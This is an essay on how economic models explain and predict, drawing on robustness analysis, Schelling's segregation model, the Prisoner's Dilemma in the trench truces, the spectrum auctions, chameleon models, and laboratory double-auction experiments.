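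Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, give the fullest defence of the practice in economics. They call the assumptions that describe the supposed mechanism "substantial", and hope that these are roughly true. Galilean assumptions remove other causes. Tractability assumptions are made only to keep the mathematics solvable, and often nobody could say what a realistic replacement would be. Suppose the substantial assumptions C yield a result R when combined with one set of tractability assumptions, V₁, and also with quite different sets V₂ and V₃. Then R probably depends on C and not on a particular tractability assumption. If we already had more confidence in C than in the tractability assumptions, we should now be more confident that the mechanism can produce R.

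Their example is a 1991 model by Paul Krugman that explains why industry clusters in one region. In the model, factory workers can move but farm workers can't, large factories produce more cheaply, and goods are costly to transport. Industry gathers in one place when the savings from size are large, firms have a lot of power over prices, and transport is cheap. To avoid modelling a transport industry, Krugman assumed that part of each shipment melts on the way, like an iceberg, which nobody believes. In 2002, Gianmarco Ottaviano and colleagues replaced this assumption with a linear transport cost, also changed how the model describes consumers' preferences, and still got the main result.

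A result that no longer holds when an assumption changes can also be informative. Krugman's model ignored the cost of moving farm goods. When Ottaviano and Jacques-François Thisse included this cost and made it high, industry stayed dispersed. Kuorikoski and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of another cause rather than a failure of the mechanism, since the original forces still operate.

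We can vary Akerlof's market in the same way. If quality is spread evenly from 0.5 to 2, buyers will pay up to $1,500. At that price, the cars on offer have an average quality of 1 and are worth exactly $1,500 to a buyer, while the owners of the best third keep theirs. If there are only two kinds of car, half of quality 0.4 and half of quality 1.8, the good ones again don't sell. Their owners would sell at $1,800, but the average car would then be worth only $1,650 to a buyer. These changes leave a weaker conclusion than Akerlof's. Hidden quality can keep good cars off the market when buyers value them more than their owners do, and the share it keeps off may be anything from none to all.

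The changes also suggest a policy. If the government scrapped every car of quality below 0.5, two-thirds of the remaining cars would sell, where none sold before. This is an explanation in the sense described earlier, because it includes what would have happened otherwise. But if real buyers and sellers behaved differently from those in the model, it would be a claim only about the model.

Critics focus on this gap between the model and real markets. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that a result shared by many models may only reflect something the models have in common. In *Buyer beware* (2011), Odenbaugh and Alexandrova conclude that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not confirmation. One of their two main objections is that some false assumptions always remain after the checking, so the surviving result may depend on them. In one of their examples, a modeller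 studying how forests change tested the assumption that a new tree instantly replaces each dead one, but left other false assumptions in place. Their other main objection is that the variants are rarely independent, because the same modellers choose them from the same set of tools, often hoping to rescue a favourite result.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, reply that no model is free of false assumptions. If one falsehood were enough to stop a model from representing a cause, a physicist who used a slightly wrong value for the gravitational constant would not be representing gravity. They also expect rival economists to be eager to find flaws in each other's results. But they concede that robustness analysis adds no empirical confirmation, that it is worthless if the substantial assumptions have no support, and that a field which never questions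 its core assumptions can't learn about real causes by varying the others.

The dispute over independence is more technical. Two thermometers are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. But whether a result follows from a set of assumptions is a matter of logic, not chance. Kuorikoski and colleagues therefore define independence by what the modeller believes. Two false assumptions are independent if she has no reason, before doing the mathematics, to expect them to distort the result in the same way. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that the kind of probabilistic independence they rely on can't be had, and that a more plausible version of the argument also fails in most cases, if not all.

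Even if Harris is right, a more modest version of the defence seems sound. Kuorikoski and Lehtinen (2009), in *Incredible Worlds, Credible Results*, describe modelling as inference from assumptions to conclusions, with the mathematics as an aid. If a critic says that Krugman's result comes from the melting shipments, a derivation without them answers the objection completely, without requiring any probabilities. But the derivation doesn't support an assumption that every variant shares. In all the versions of the used-car market above, buyers can't learn anything about a particular car. If a mechanic could tell them its quality for a few dollars, nearly all the cars would sell. Varying the spread of quality would not reveal this, so someone has to find out what real buyers know.

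### Imaginary cities and theoretical cases

On the other main account, economists learn from a model by comparing it with the world, even if the model doesn't isolate a real part of it. Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian proposed in 1978 that many economic models are caricatures. We may recognise a politician more quickly from a cartoon that enlarges their nose, even though the cartoon doesn't approximate their face. Similarly, Akerlof assumed that buyers know nothing about individual cars in order to exaggerate an ignorance that real buyers have to some degree.

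The economist Robert Sugden prefers to describe models as credible worlds. In *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, he compares this account with Cartwright's account of capacities. His favourite example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated housing. Schelling put dimes and pennies on a checkerboard to represent two groups of households, and left some squares empty. In one version, each household is content if at least a third of its neighbours belong to its own group, so every household would accept being in the minority. A household that is not content moves to an empty square where it will be.

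If the two groups alternate like the colours of the board, a household in the middle has eight neighbours, four of each kind, and nobody wants to move. But the pattern is fragile. Suppose a blue household has three blue neighbours and five red ones, which is enough to keep it content because 3/8 is more than a third. If a blue neighbour leaves to take a job elsewhere, only two of the remaining seven are blue, or about 29%, and the household moves. Other blue households nearby then lose a blue neighbour, and some of them may move as well. The household may also upset red households where it settles. A red household that was barely content with two red neighbours out of six is no longer content when the new arrival makes it two out of seven.

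Most moves take households towards their own group, so the groups separate until people stop moving. In standard computer versions, households that want just 30% or more of their neighbours to be like them typically end up with about 70%. Romans Pancs and Nicolaas Vriend showed in 2007 that segregation can arise even when everyone would most like a perfectly mixed neighbourhood. Mäki notes that the result depends on the board having enough households and enough empty squares for them to move around.

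Sugden compares inferring from the checkerboard to real cities with ordinary induction. If we knew that the same causes had produced segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Pittsburgh, we would expect to find them in Cleveland too. He thinks we can reason the same way from model cities if they are credible, meaning that they could be real given what we know about how the world works.

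Cleveland shares laws, banks and a history with Detroit, but the checkerboard does not, which weakens the comparison. Schelling left out rival explanations of segregation, namely landlords who turn people away, lenders who refuse mortgages by neighbourhood and differences in income, to see what preferences alone could do. Mäki therefore concludes that the model shows how segregation could have come about, but not why it did. To claim that the same mechanism is at work in Detroit, one would need evidence about how families there choose where to live, for example, and whether they leave when a few neighbours change.

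Schelling's checkerboard model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice. It is a counterexample to the common inference from one to the other, even if it resembles no real city. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, distinguish this use of a theory from prediction. On their definition, a theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows from every plausible way of modelling the situation, and it criticises an argument if the argument fails under at least one of them. Schelling's model criticises the inference from segregation to strong prejudice, but doesn't predict segregation in a city where people seldom move.

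The same economists, Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler, had earlier argued in *Economic Models as Analogies* that models are theoretical cases. An economist faced with a new problem looks for similar cases among models, experiments and historical episodes. In a passage quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why economics is case-based*, they say that on this view "models cannot be wrong" as long as the mathematics is correct. The view explains why economists feel that they learn from assumptions they know to be false. But the only possible error is then in judging that a real situation is similar to the model, and the model itself can't help with that judgement.

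Cartwright similarly thinks that models are mostly like parables, which listeners have to interpret, rather than fables, which usually come with a moral. In the parable of the vineyard, labourers who worked for one hour get the same pay as those who worked all day. Its opening line compares the kingdom of heaven to the man who hires them, but someone who heard only about the hiring and the pay might think it was a lesson about wages. Readers may likewise take the lesson of Schelling's model to be about race, about housing, or about any situation in which people react to their neighbours. Each reading is consistent with the mathematics, but they lead to different expectations about new cases.

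### Choosing from a library

The economist Dani Rodrik accepts that economists have many contradictory models, and thinks this is a strength. In *Economics Rules* (2015) he describes the discipline as a library of models, each right about some settings. Economists add to the library by describing new possibilities, and they seldom discard a model. The skill is in choosing the right model for a setting, for example by deciding whether employers compete for workers before predicting the effect of a minimum wage.

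Rodrik's main test is whether a model's critical assumptions hold. An assumption is critical if making it more realistic would substantially change the conclusion. This test is better than asking whether the assumptions are realistic in general, and it gives robustness analysis a clear purpose, which is to find the critical assumptions by varying them. For Akerlof's market, we have found that the conclusion depends heavily on how bad the worst cars are, how much more buyers value cars than owners do, and whether buyers can find out what they are getting, but hardly at all on whether quality is spread evenly or comes in two kinds.

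Rodrik also recommends checking whether the mechanism is operating and whether the model's other implications are true. If owners keep their good vehicles off the market, used vehicles should need more repairs than similar ones that were never resold. Eric Bond tested this on American pickup trucks in 1982 and found no such difference among trucks of similar age and mileage. This suggests that Akerlof's model was the wrong one for that market, because buyers could judge quality well enough or sellers had other reasons to sell, but it doesn't refute his reasoning.

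The danger of Rodrik's view is that a large enough library will contain a model for any outcome. As with domain assumptions, the economist therefore has to check the critical assumptions independently of the outcome, and preferably beforehand. If the evidence doesn't settle which model applies, the sensible course, described by Gilboa and colleagues, is to predict only what all the plausible models imply.

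### How far the explanations reach

When economists praise their models, it is often for how much the models cover. *Is Economics Queen of the Social Sciences?* (Cartwright 2025) quotes Jonathan Gruber telling MIT students that economists can "explain a wide variety of phenomena" with very few basic assumptions. In the 1980s, the philosopher Philip Kitcher developed a theory of explanation along these lines, in which scientists explain by unifying, or using the same few patterns of argument to derive many different facts. He also required the patterns to be strict, because a pattern that fits any fact, such as "God wanted it so", doesn't explain any of them.

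Akerlof's argument does well by this standard. He applied it to used cars, health insurance for older people, credit in poor countries and hiring. In insurance, the buyers know more than the sellers. Suppose that people's expected medical costs are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and that each person would pay up to 1.5 times her own expected cost for cover. At a premium of $1,500, only people with expected costs of $1,000 or more buy it. Their average cost is $1,500, so the insurer just breaks even. The healthier half go uninsured, although each of them would have paid more than it costs to cover her.

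This market follows the same pattern as the used-car market, except that the customers who are cheapest to insure leave instead of the best cars. The numbers are the same too, yet the car market disappeared completely, while half the people in this one have insurance. The argument can therefore explain why good trades fail to happen in different markets, but we can't use it to estimate how many fail, because that depends on details that someone has to measure in each market. Meeting Kitcher's standard also doesn't show that the mechanism is present in a given case, since a pattern that unifies a dozen markets on paper may operate in only half of them.

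Schelling thought that his model could apply to any two groups that people can tell apart, including boys and girls, or officers and enlisted men. It can apply this widely because it assumes little about housing. It needs only people who care who is near them, who can move, and whose moves change the surroundings of others. Where these conditions hold, we have reason to suspect that people may have wanted less sorting than we see. This does not yet explain the pattern, since a school that seats boys and girls separately would produce the same one.

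## The view that many simple models neither predict nor explain

Sceptics doubt that many economic models predict well or get the important causes right. They think much of economists' confidence in simple models comes from the feeling of understanding that these models give. For example, someone who has worked through Schelling's checkerboard may feel that she understands why cities are segregated, even though she has learned nothing about how any real family chose its home.

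### Three claims that can't all be true

Reiss (2012), in *The explanation paradox*, observes that many people hold three beliefs about economic models: that the models are false, that they still explain things, and that only true accounts explain. At least one of these beliefs must be wrong.

Mäki rejects the claim that models are false, because he thinks an unrealistic model may be true about the one cause it isolates. Sugden (2013), in *How fictional accounts can explain*, instead rejects the claim that only true accounts explain. He thinks a credible fiction can explain real events by resembling them.

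Reiss rejects both answers. He argues that many assumptions in economics, unlike the assumption of no air resistance, don't set a measurable quantity to zero, so economists don't know which part of the model is supposed to be true. He also doubts that a model's credibility matters much, because economists learn in their training what to find credible. He concludes that the paradox is genuine and likely to remain. In *On a paradox of truth*, Mäki (2013) replies that Reiss never states the paradox clearly.

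The philosophers Alexandrova and Northcott, in *It's Just a Feeling*, reject the remaining claim, that economic models explain. By economic models they mean the idealised models of rational choice typical of mainstream economics. They reject Reiss's view that the form of the assumptions prevents economists from isolating a cause, but they think economists lack evidence that they have isolated one. If economists had isolated a cause, they could combine the model with what they know about disturbing factors and predict the result. Alexandrova and Northcott say that when experimenters test claims taken from economic models, the claims soon fail under disturbances that the modeller left out.

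### Why a feeling of understanding is not an explanation

Reiss's main example is the economist Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of where shops locate. Two shops stand on one street, and customers consider price and distance. A shop that moves towards its rival becomes the nearer one for some of the customers between them, so both shops should end up close together in the middle. People who learn this often feel they understand why shops cluster and why rival political parties offer similar policies.

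Alexandrova and Northcott reply that a small change in the assumption about travel reverses the result. Suppose 100 customers live evenly spaced along a mile-long street, and each buys one item. The goods cost the shops nothing, and each shop sets its most profitable price given the other's price. If a trip of d miles bothers a customer as much as paying $d, two shops at opposite ends each charge $1 and earn $50. If one shop moves a quarter of a mile inwards, it can charge $1.08, sell to 54 customers and earn about $59.

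Suppose instead that the trip bothers the customer as much as paying $d². Shops at the ends again earn $50 each. But if one moves inwards by the same quarter of a mile, its rival cuts its price to 69 cents, and the shop that moved can charge only 81 cents. It sells to 54 customers but earns $44, so it would have done better to stay at the end.

Few people who feel they understand clustering have an opinion about whether the inconvenience of a trip rises in proportion to the distance or to its square. Alexandrova and Northcott infer that these people understand the result less well than they think.

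Alexandrova and Northcott suggest several reasons why a model may feel explanatory when it isn't. A model can make an outcome less surprising without identifying its cause, and it is easy to find a story that fits an event after it has happened. Students who spend years on game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, also begin to see games everywhere. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares the pleasure of finding an explanation to sexual pleasure, which may have evolved to encourage reproduction. Alexandrova and Northcott add that sexual pleasure is not a test of whether reproduction has taken place, and the pleasure of finding an explanation is likewise not a test of whether a model explains anything.

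They do accept that a feeling shared by many intelligent economists is fallible evidence. Their argument is therefore a reason to distrust the feeling, but to show that a particular model fails to explain, we have to compare it with the events.

### Truces in the trenches

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. In the usual story, two prisoners betray each other to a prosecutor. Northcott and Alexandrova (2015), in *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much*, found almost 16,000 articles about the game published since 1960 in the JSTOR database, but very few that applied it carefully to a real event. They examined the most famous of these applications, which they think is arguably the best.

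On parts of the Western Front in the First World War, enemy soldiers informally agreed to limit the fighting, for example by not shooting at mealtimes, although their senior commanders strongly opposed this. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod explained these truces as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. He relied on the work of the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who had gathered diaries, letters and recollections from nearly all of Britain's 57 divisions.

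Suppose that each day a battalion scores 3 if both sides hold their fire and 1 if both shoot to kill. If only one side shoots, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. On any single day, shooting scores higher whatever the enemy does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But soldiers in trenches faced the same enemy for long periods. Suppose the enemy plays "tit for tat", which means holding fire at first and then copying what the other side did the day before. A battalion that shoots today and holds its fire tomorrow scores 5 and then 0, instead of 3 and 3. It gains 2 points today and loses 3 tomorrow, so the attack lowers its expected score if the chance of facing the same enemy tomorrow is above two-thirds.

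Much of Ashworth's evidence fits this account. Soldiers answered a breach of the truce with limited retaliation. They expertly shot up an empty barn to show that they could do harm. Experienced soldiers taught newcomers the local rules, so a truce could outlast the men who began it.

Axelrod's best evidence is how the truces ended. Senior commanders began ordering frequent raids on enemy trenches, and soldiers could not fake a raid because it had to produce either prisoners or casualties. Each raid led to another, and the truces collapsed.

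Northcott and Alexandrova reply that much of the evidence doesn't fit. Retaliation was typically three times as strong as the breach. If both sides had played tit for tat, there would have been no breaches, but breaches were common, and soldiers had to develop ways of restoring calm afterwards. Axelrod himself acknowledged that rituals and a sense of moral obligation helped to sustain the truces, and that his theory did not cover them. The biggest gap is that repetition can't explain why truces existed only about a quarter of the time, by Ashworth's estimate. Soldiers on the rest of the front also faced the same enemy day after day.

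Ashworth could explain much of it. Truces formed overwhelmingly between ordinary units, while elite units had different attitudes and incentives. He also described tactics that Axelrod doesn't mention. Infantry had their gunners shell the opposing infantry, who would then press their own gunners to stop firing. This worked better than attacking the enemy's guns, which were hard to reach.

The statistician Gelman, in *Methodology as ideology*, goes further and argues that the soldiers were not generally in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Marginal Revolution's *No Prisoner's Dilemma on the Western Front* (2005) asks why shooting at the enemy would have been in a soldier's interest. If firing exposes the man who fires, the battalion that shoots alone might score 2 instead of 5. Holding fire is then the better response to an enemy who is also holding fire, even if the two sides will never meet again. In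 Good Authority, a political science publication, Gelman credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the point in a 1986 review.

This objection also weakens Axelrod's evidence about the raids. If soldiers held their fire only to stay alive, raids that they could not avoid or fake would also have ended the truces. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know what a soldier gained by shooting at an enemy who was not shooting back. Axelrod argued this point only briefly and informally.

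The as-if defence, that the game describes the soldiers' choices rather than their thoughts, fails here. It requires the game to predict those choices correctly, and the predictions about breaches and retaliation were wrong.

Northcott and Alexandrova are perhaps too demanding when they criticize the model for not showing how truces began, because a model of why something lasts need not explain its origin. Axelrod could also say that reciprocity was one real cause among several. Northcott and Alexandrova answer that the soldiers already knew this. One soldier wrote a story in which the British, ordered to raid, visit the German trench with a stray German dog and offer it, along with money, to anyone who will volunteer as a prisoner. The Germans refuse, but hand over a fresh corpse on condition that it gets a decent burial. The soldier clearly understood reciprocity, and why raids threatened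 it, without any game theory.

They admit that a single case proves little, but add that biologists who reviewed the evidence on animals in 1995 and 2002 found hardly any natural examples of the game, and that the most convincing case involved a virus. In the laboratory, many people cooperate at first, though most learn to act selfishly in one-off games after some practice, as the theory predicts. So the theory predicts behavior with some success under controlled conditions, but researchers can't assume that it will do the same for banks or armies.

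### The spectrum auctions

Alexandrova and Northcott consider the American spectrum auctions a much better test of economic theory, because economists had to design an auction that worked. The US government began auctioning licences to use radio frequencies in 1994, and a bad design would have failed publicly and at great cost.

The designers could draw on auction models in which open bidding helps. A firm that is unsure what a licence is worth can learn from its rivals' bids, so the licence is more likely to go to the firm that can make the best use of it. But the standard models described the sale of a single item. The government had many licences to sell, and some were worth more together than apart.

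Suppose two licences are for sale. A national company would pay $10 million for both but nothing for just one. A local company needs only one, and would pay $6 million for either. The national company should get both, since $10 million is more than $6 million. But it won't pay more than $10 million for both, so at least one licence would have to cost $5 million or less, and the local company would then want that one. If the local company gets a licence instead, nobody buys the other, so its price falls to zero. The local company would then switch to the free licence unless its own were free too. But if both were free, the national company would want the pair, so no set of prices balances supply and demand.

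Open bidding also becomes risky for the national company. When the price of each licence reaches $5 million, the company may be the highest bidder on only one. If it stops, it has spent $5 million on a useless licence. If it keeps bidding until its rival drops out at $6 million, it pays $12 million for a pair worth $10 million. A cautious company might never try for the pair, and the licences would then go to less valuable uses.

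The economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson proposed that the government sell all the licences at the same time, in rounds, and keep the bidding open on every licence until nobody wanted to raise any bid. A company outbid on one licence could then switch to another. Under an "activity rule", companies that held back in the early rounds could bid on fewer licences later, so they could not simply wait to see what others did. Charles Plott and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology tested auction rules on volunteers who bid for real money.

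Alexandrova and Northcott think the auctions' success is explained by a set of causal claims that the designers had tested by experiment. The models inspired those claims, but careful designers did not rely on the models alone. Alexandrova and Northcott agree that the auctions markedly increased revenue and had other benefits, and count them as a rare real success for economics.

Milgrom credits theory with a larger role. He later proved that if every bidder regards the licences as substitutes and bids straightforwardly, this kind of auction ends close to the competitive equilibrium. He also showed that such an equilibrium may not exist if some bidders need several licences together. On this account, the designers learned from theory which facts about the bidders mattered most, and why.

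Both accounts seem right about different parts of the work. A theorist can explain the national company's problem exactly, so models contribute more than inspiration. But the designers could not learn from the theory how many companies had this problem, or whether real bidders would behave sensibly in a long and complicated auction. If they had relied on the single-item models, they would have had no warning of the problem.

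### Chameleons

The designers of the auctions had to find out whether their advice worked. A model that influences policy more indirectly may never face such a test. In *Chameleons* (2020), Paul Pfleiderer, who teaches finance at Stanford, calls some of these models "chameleons", meaning that their connection to the real world is doubtful but people apply their conclusions to the economy without enough criticism.

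*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes a passage that describes how this happens. An economist builds what Pfleiderer calls a bookshelf model, which derives a result from some assumptions and may have no other purpose. Others then cite the model as having shown the result, without mentioning the assumptions. If a critic objects to the assumptions, the people citing the model reply that all models are unrealistic, or that the result should be taken seriously until someone refutes it with data. Pfleiderer calls this treating the result as "innocent until proven guilty".

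One example is DeAngelo and Stulz's *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*. A bank has high leverage if it gets most of its money from depositors and lenders rather than shareholders. The paper assumes that investors will pay extra for debt they can easily turn into cash, and it leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest. Under these assumptions, high leverage is best for banks.

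Suppose investors want 3% a year on a safe investment but accept 2% on bank deposits because they can withdraw the money at any time. A bank that replaces $5 million of shareholders' money with deposits then saves $50,000 a year. If borrowing has no disadvantages, the bank should borrow as much as it can. But suppose the extra deposits raise the chance of a failure within the year by half a percentage point, and a failure would cost the bank and everyone else $20 million. The expected cost of the added risk is $100,000 a year, twice the saving.

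DeAngelo and Stulz had a good reason to leave so much out of their model. They wanted to show that high leverage could arise without taxes or subsidies, which is a fair answer to anyone who treats high leverage as proof of such distortions. But in the abstract of *Why High Leverage is Optimal for Banks*, they also say that their model can explain why limits on leverage make it harder for regulated banks to compete with unregulated ones. According to *Bank liquidity and equity* (2015), the law firm Davis Polk eagerly took up the model in the debate over regulation.

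Pfleiderer wants economists to pass a model through a "real world filter" before they use it for policy, by comparing the assumptions that drive the result with what they already know. They shouldn't wait for a decisive statistical test, which may never come. Here the model would fail because it leaves out the costs of bank failures, which everybody knows can hurt people who never dealt with the banks. Admati and Hellwig (2018), in *Bank Leverage, Welfare, and Regulation*, object to all such models on these grounds, and argue that the case for high leverage depends critically on special and unrealistic assumptions. The model could stay on the bookshelf as a proof about idealised banks, but regulators shouldn't use it to set limits.

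If economists apply the filter only to the assumptions that Rodrik calls critical, it need not reject every model, even though no model's assumptions are true. Economists will still disagree about some cases, but users of a chameleon avoid that disagreement altogether.

The economist Paul Romer made a related complaint in 2015 about "mathiness", his term for work that looks like mathematical theory but connects its symbols only loosely to its words. Readers of such work may take a result about the symbols for one about the world. In the banking example, "optimal" means best under the model's conditions, but a legislator who sees the word in a title will probably think of real banks. According to *Why we all need to be clear on the limits of economic theories* (DeLong, 2015), Romer wanted economists to keep academic factions and politics out of their science. Outsiders can't easily judge an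 author's motives, but they can ask whether each term means the same thing in the conclusion as it does in the mathematics.

### What simple models can still do

Defenders of simple models have good replies to the sceptics, though each reply claims less than economists often claim for their models.

One defence of these models is that they suggest hypotheses that nobody would otherwise have tested. The auction models did this, and Northcott and Alexandrova accept that the Prisoner's Dilemma has helped researchers think about how entrepreneurs deal with their investors. But the evidence then comes from the later tests, so a model that has inspired no successful tests deserves little credit. It may even do harm by directing attention to the wrong things. Northcott and Alexandrova think this happened with the trenches, where the Prisoner's Dilemma led people to ask why truces lasted and to neglect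 the question of why most of the front had none.

Another reply is that a model can prove that something is possible. Schelling's checkerboard model showed that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, and the Prisoner's Dilemma shows that a bad outcome can arise without anyone being foolish or wicked. But proving that something can happen doesn't establish how often it does, or whether the model explains any particular price war.

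Models also help people check arguments made in words. An essay published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking concedes that people have made disastrous decisions by relying on wrong models, such as those that banks used to value mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The essay still supports the use of models in economics, because they make it easier to see whether an argument is consistent and to follow a long chain of reasoning.

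In Hotelling's model of shops on a street, for example, the verbal argument that each shop gains by moving towards its rival leaves out the rival's price cut. The calculation reveals this omission and shows that the conclusion can reverse depending on how much people dislike long trips. Sceptics cite this reversal to show that the model explains little, but nobody would have found it without the mathematics. Finding out which assumption about travel is right for a given street still requires asking the customers.

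## How well supply and demand predicts

Economists can test whether a market settles where supply meets demand only if they know where the two curves cross. Outside the laboratory they hardly ever know this, because they see the prices people paid but not the prices at which those people would have refused to trade. In a laboratory market, the experimenter can set those limits.

### Markets where the experimenter knows the curves

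Edward Chamberlin, an economist at Harvard, published an early experiment of this kind in 1948. He gave each student a card that made them a buyer or a seller of one unit of an imaginary good. A buyer's card showed the most they could pay, and a seller's card showed the least they could accept. A buyer with a $3 card who paid $2 made an imaginary profit of $1. The buyers' cards, ordered from highest to lowest, give the demand curve, and the sellers' cards, ordered from lowest to highest, give the supply curve. The experimenter therefore knew the equilibrium in advance, while each student knew only their own card.

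Chamberlin's students walked around the room and bargained in pairs, and the results differed from the theory's predictions. Prices varied a good deal from one sale to the next, and the average price was usually below the predicted one, according to *Vernon Smith's Insomnia and the Dawn of Economics as Experimental Science* (Bergstrom, 2002). *Experimental Markets and Chamberlin's Excess Trading Conjecture* (Bergstrom, 2004) reports that students made more sales than predicted in 42 of Chamberlin's 46 markets and never made fewer.

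People can trade too much even when every trade benefits both sides. In one of Bergstrom's examples, sixteen sellers have a cost of $10 and eight have a cost of $30, while eight buyers value the good at $40 and sixteen value it at $20. The equilibrium price is $20. At that price, the sixteen low-cost sellers sell to the eight high-value buyers and to eight of the others, for a total profit of $320. But suppose the high-value buyers meet only the high-cost sellers. They can agree on $35, while everyone else agrees on $15. Now there are 24 sales and everybody gains, yet the total profit is only $240, because the eight extra units cost $30 each to supply and the eight extra buyers value them at only $20.

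Chamberlin's procedure explains why he never saw fewer sales than the equilibrium number. In four or five markets, he found a buyer and a seller who could still have traded profitably, and he recorded a sale between them. Bergstrom proves that once no such pair is left, the number of sales can't be below the equilibrium number. Chamberlin's records therefore couldn't have shown too few sales, whatever the students did, although the students' behaviour did produce the many markets with too many sales.

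Vernon Smith had taken part in Chamberlin's exercise at Harvard. He later decided that anyone trying to show that the theory fails should first test it under favourable conditions. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith 1962) describes two changes he made to the exercise. First, traders called out bids and offers to the whole room, as on a stock exchange, an arrangement economists call a double auction. Second, when trading stopped, Smith opened a new "day" with the same cards, so that students could learn from the previous day's prices.

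In Smith's first test, eleven buyers held cards from $3.25 down to 75 cents, and eleven sellers held cards covering the same range. The supply and demand curves cross at a price of $2.00 and six sales. Smith pointed out that the cards alone don't guarantee this outcome, because every buyer could have bought from the seller whose card showed the same number, making eleven sales with no profit for anyone. There were five sales on the first day, at an average of $1.80. By the fifth day there were six, at an average of $2.03, and a typical price was about 7 cents away from $2.00.

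Smith also tested whether the model predicts changes. In an experiment with a class of graduate students, he gave the buyers new cards after four days, which raised the equilibrium price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The average price overshot to $3.68 the next day, then fell to $3.52. The model's predictions were novel in a strong sense because it had no adjustable numbers for Smith to fit.

In two of the ten tests, prices clearly missed the equilibrium. In one of these, every seller's card was marked $3.10, so sellers would have made no profit at the equilibrium price. They held out for more, and the price stayed about 20 cents above equilibrium even after Smith reduced demand. When he repeated this design with real money and paid an extra five cents for each completed trade, every sale on the third day was at $3.10.

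In the other failed test, only sellers could call out prices, as in a shop. Several buyers paid too much on the first day and refused high offers afterwards, and the average price fell to $2.12, below the equilibrium of $2.25. It moved back towards $2.25 when Smith let buyers make offers too. The supply and demand curves were the same throughout, so they can't explain the difference in price.

Smith concluded that even small markets tend strongly towards equilibrium as long as traders can't collude and all bids, offers and sales are public. He kept the supply and demand curves fixed for several days at a time, which he noted is unlikely in real markets.

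Teachers in many countries now run similar markets on MobLab, an online platform. In 2020, economists published an analysis of about 2,000 classroom experiments on the platform, with 9,023 trading periods. In the most common design, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and the theory predicted 13 sales at a price between 110 and 114. Across all the markets, prices started about 15% above equilibrium on average, then converged to within 2% of it. Students made about 10% fewer sales than predicted and earned about 82% of the largest possible total profit, though those at community colleges earned only about 70%.

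This is a good record for a model with nothing to adjust, especially since most students were not trading for money and most classes played only one or two periods. It also doesn't simply show that students are selfish and calculating. In a bargaining game from the same collection, one student proposes how to divide some money and another accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second student rejects it, both get nothing. Two people who cared only about money would settle on a tiny offer, but the most common offer was half.

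Supply and demand predicts the direction of a price change better than the exact price. In a separate set of 243 classroom markets, prices moved in the predicted direction about 90% of the time when conditions changed. The average price was close to the equilibrium price in about 70% of cases, but statistically consistent with it in only about 5%.

### Traders who choose at random

Smith's results could mean that people are good at finding profitable trades, or that a double auction makes good trades hard to miss. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tried to separate the two explanations by replacing people with computer programs that made random bids and offers. The programs did not learn, remember or try to make a profit. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it, and no seller could accept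 less than its cost. They still reached close to 100% efficiency, meaning they earned nearly all of the largest possible total profit.

Smith's first market can show why this works. Suppose a seller offers a unit at $2.00, and each buyer picks a random bid between zero and the number on its card. A buyer with a $3.25 card bids enough to buy the unit 38% of the time, a buyer with a $2.25 card 11% of the time, and a buyer with a $1.75 card never. The buyers with the most to gain therefore tend to trade first, without anyone intending it, and so do the sellers with the lowest costs.

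Efficiency can also be high when the wrong people trade or when individual prices are far from the equilibrium. The largest possible total profit in Smith's first market is $7.50, and the sixth sale adds nothing to it because both cards are marked $2.00. If a buyer with a $1.75 card takes the place of one with a $2.25 card, total profit falls by 50 cents, so efficiency is still 93%. Critics of Gode and Sunder say that prices in the simulations did not really converge, despite the high efficiency. They add that the ban on trading at a loss describes how a sensible trader behaves and isn't part of the auction's rules.

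These random traders together earn nearly the same total profit as they would if they were all maximising. That result fits the as-if defence, but it also weakens Friedman's appeal to skill and selection, since no trader in the simulations was skilled and none went out of business. An economist who sees an efficient auction therefore can't conclude that the traders maximise, or that they would do so under other rules.

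Market efficiency depends heavily on the trading rules. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2008), in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior*, noticed that Gode and Sunder's program cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after every sale, so the remaining traders could draw new random prices. LiCalzi and colleagues simulated markets of 200 traders, 500 times with this rule and 500 times without it. Average efficiency was 91% with the rule and 50% without it, when each trader got only one random draw. A model consisting only of supply and demand curves gives the same prediction in both cases.

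People are less dependent on such rules, because someone whose bid has attracted no seller can raise it without being told to. LiCalzi and colleagues note that other researchers have constructed markets in which random traders do much worse than humans. The students on MobLab seem to have traded in a way somewhere between random and strategic. When one price was higher than the last, the next tended to be lower, with a correlation of −0.46 between successive changes. Random trading implies a correlation of about −0.5, while two theories of more sophisticated traders imply zero or a positive correlation. But buyers with high values traded early more consistently than they would have under random trading, and the sophisticated theories did better in small markets.

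Random traders can also help explain a failure of the equilibrium model. In the tomato market, a legal maximum of $25 should make no difference, because the equilibrium price is $20. But price limits of this kind do have effects in laboratory markets, and *Double Auction Dynamics* (Gode and Sunder 2003) accounts for many of these effects, though not all, with a model of random traders. The reason may be roughly that if sellers can't ask for more than $25, their random offers are lower on average, and so are the early prices.

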